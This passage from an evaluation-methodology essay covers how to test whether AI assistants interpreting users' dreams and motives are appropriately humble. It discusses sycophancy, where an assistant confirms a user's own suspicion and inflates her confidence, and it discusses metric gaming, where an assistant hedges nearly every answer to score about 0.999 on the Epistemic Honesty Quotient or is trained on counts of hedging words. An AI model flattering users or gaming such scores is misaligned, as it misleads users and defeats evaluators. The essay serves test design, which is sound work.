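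The tester has to keep users from recognizing their own reading by an obvious clue, as Ruth would if only hers mentioned a train. The other three readings should therefore be written for people with similar dreams, and the tester should remove names and repeated details from all four. These steps make the test harder and may remove some of what made a good reading specific. All four readings should also be about equally flattering, so that users don't just choose the nicest one.

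A specific reading can still be false. If Ruth writes that she always gives up, she will easily recognise a reading that calls her a quitter, even though she finished six of her ten projects. Recognising it does not show whether the assistant has understood her or repeated her own mistake in different words. A failed lineup does not show that the readings are false either, since "you want other people to like you" may be true of all 40 users.

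The same users can help estimate $w$, the share of wrong readings that people accept. Before they choose among the four readings, the tester can ask them whether each one is true of them. If they accept 70% of the readings written for other people, their acceptance of their own is weak evidence that it is right. The 70% only approximates $w$, because some readings written for other people will also be true of these users.

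### What graders can judge

Graders cannot know what Ruth's dream means, but they can judge from the conversation alone whether a reply claims more than her message supports. A tester might ask them whether the reply mentions a rival explanation, identifies the evidence it relies on, or gives advice that makes sense only if one explanation is true. Graders are more likely to agree on these narrow questions than on whether a reply is "humble".

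Graders can agree closely. Two people independently sorted 560 replies from the study by Şenol and colleagues into refusals, qualified answers, and unqualified answers that were right or wrong, and they disagreed on 25. Fong and colleagues compared a model's grades with those of two psychologists on 120 replies. Agreement on the category labels was 0.82, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A model that grades this well can check thousands of replies that psychologists would not have time to read.

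Graders who agree can still be wrong about Ruth's motives. Nisbett and Wilson's readers and observers agreed closely and were often wrong together. Model graders learned from what people write, so they may share the same common-sense theories. They can also make consistent errors in applying a scoring rule. Şenol and colleagues found that their automatic classifier exaggerated the differences between models compared with human coders. A tester should therefore keep some human grading, hide which assistant wrote each reply, and write instructions that don't ask what Ruth really felt.

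### Bayesian truth serum

Users may say that a reading helped because they want to be polite. In 2004, Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a way to reward honest answers when nobody can verify them, which he called the *Bayesian truth serum*. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. If $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of people who give answer $k$ and $\bar{y}_k$ is the average predicted share (a geometric mean), everyone who gives answer $k$ receives

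$$\log \frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} ,$$

plus a separate reward for predicting the others' answers accurately.

The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose a tester asks 1,000 users whether an assistant pressed them to accept its reading. If 30% say yes, and the average predictions were 15% for "yes" and 85% for "no", those who said yes score about 0.69 and those who said no score about −0.19. The method assumes that people treat their own experience as evidence about others. Someone who felt pressed will expect more people to have felt pressed than someone who did not, so people should expect their honest answer to be more common than others predict.

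Prelec proved that honesty is then each person's best strategy if everyone else is honest, but only under strong assumptions. The proof requires many respondents who start with the same beliefs about the population and update them by Bayes' rule. Respondents who share an opinion must also draw the same conclusion from it about everyone else. Real users may not reason like this, and most would have to trust that honesty is their best strategy.

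Even if it works perfectly, the method rewards honesty rather than accuracy. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers could all have said honestly that the position of the stockings did not affect them, and still been wrong. There is also no crowd with independent knowledge of why Ruth closed the form. Running the same language model 1,000 times would not create one, because the copies would share the same training and many of the same mistakes. The method is better suited to asking what users experienced, such as whether they felt pressured, than to asking whether an interpretation was true.

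### Approval now and judgment later

Immediate approval is easy to collect, but people may approve of a conversation that has misled them, as Anthropic's data on disempowerment suggested. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that even a perfectly rational user can be misled. Suppose Ruth suspects that she is afraid, and the assistant chooses what to tell her on the assumption that she is right. If she treats its response as independent evidence, she will become more confident without getting closer to the truth. Her increased confidence, or her gratitude for it, would be a poor measure of the assistant's humility.

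A tester could instead ask Ruth six weeks later whether she regrets anything she did because of the reading. Regret can reveal harm that was not visible at the time. But someone who still believes a false reading has no reason to regret it, and someone may regret a sensible decision that turned out badly. People who were upset may also ignore the follow-up.

Independent reflection is more informative if the tester has a comparison group. Suppose the tester randomly divides 200 people who are putting off an application into two equal groups. One group hears the interpretation that they may be afraid of failing, and the other answers open questions. Six weeks later, everyone explains the delay in their own words, before anyone reminds them of the conversation. If 60 people in the first group mention fear and 35 in the second do, the interpretation probably changed how about 25 people explain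 themselves. Without the comparison group, a tester might count all 60 as confirming the interpretation.

This measures influence, which can be good or bad. The reading may have helped those 25 people see something true. But a humble assistant should have less influence when it has less evidence, so the tester could compare well-supported readings with weak ones. If both change people's accounts equally, the assistant's expressions of doubt aren't making people more cautious about the weak ones.

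Some readings also imply checkable predictions. The assistant could record a 70% chance that Ruth would accept the job if the company offered it without an interview, and the tester could keep the prediction from her so that it did not affect her choice. If the company later made that offer, the tester could calculate a Brier score from her decision. The score would test the reading only indirectly, since Ruth might accept because she needed the money.

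### A score that is hard to game

The easiest way to measure humility is to count words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". DeVilling proposes comparing a reply's confidence with the evidence for it, and suggests measuring confidence partly by the presence of hedges. DeVilling presents this as a guiding principle, not a finished test. If a developer trained a model on a count of hedges, "Perhaps it seems that you may possibly fear failure" would score much higher than "I'm going only by your relief, and frightened people feel relieved too", although the second reply gives Ruth much more useful information.

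The Epistemic Honesty Quotient has a similar weakness. It treats any qualified answer as restraint, even if the answer is made up. A model that says an invented film "may have been directed by Jane Smith" therefore gets credit for holding back. The overall score gives a weight of 0.30 to restraint, 0.45 to avoiding unqualified false answers and 0.25 to calibration on unqualified answers. Suppose a model qualified 2,990 of its 3,000 answers and gave the other ten correctly with full confidence. It would score

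$$0.30 \times \frac{2990}{3000} + 0.45 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 1 \approx 0.999 ,$$

well above the best score in the study, which was 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet. Şenol and colleagues also tested whether models could find an answer after it had been put back into the document, which guards against mistaking poor reading for restraint, but this result does not enter the score.

To resist such tricks, a tester can combine tests that make opposite demands. The table shows how five habits would probably fare.

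| The assistant's habit | Count of hedging words | Relevant fact added | Irrelevant fact added | Objection repeated without a reason | Lineup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds "maybe" to the same stock reading | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Keeps its first reading whatever happens | Fails if it sounds certain | Fails | Passes | Passes | May pass |
| Adopts whatever the user suggests | Depends on its wording | Passes | May fail | Fails | May pass |
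| Always declines to interpret | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes | Has nothing to enter |
| Revises its reading for good reasons | May fail | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes if it had enough information |

Only the last habit does well on every test except the count of hedging words, which is a good reason to leave that count out. The tester should also require a minimum score on each remaining test instead of averaging them. With an average, an assistant that never changes its mind could offset a low score for ignoring relevant facts with high scores for resisting irrelevant facts and repeated objections.

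An assistant could pass all of these tests and still be wrong about people, so the tester should add hidden-answer tasks that resemble the readings as closely as possible. These would check whether the assistant is right more often when it sounds more confident. The tester also needs new cases for each round, because a developer could train a model on published ones. The model might then learn how to respond to Ruth's relief without learning to respond to reasons.
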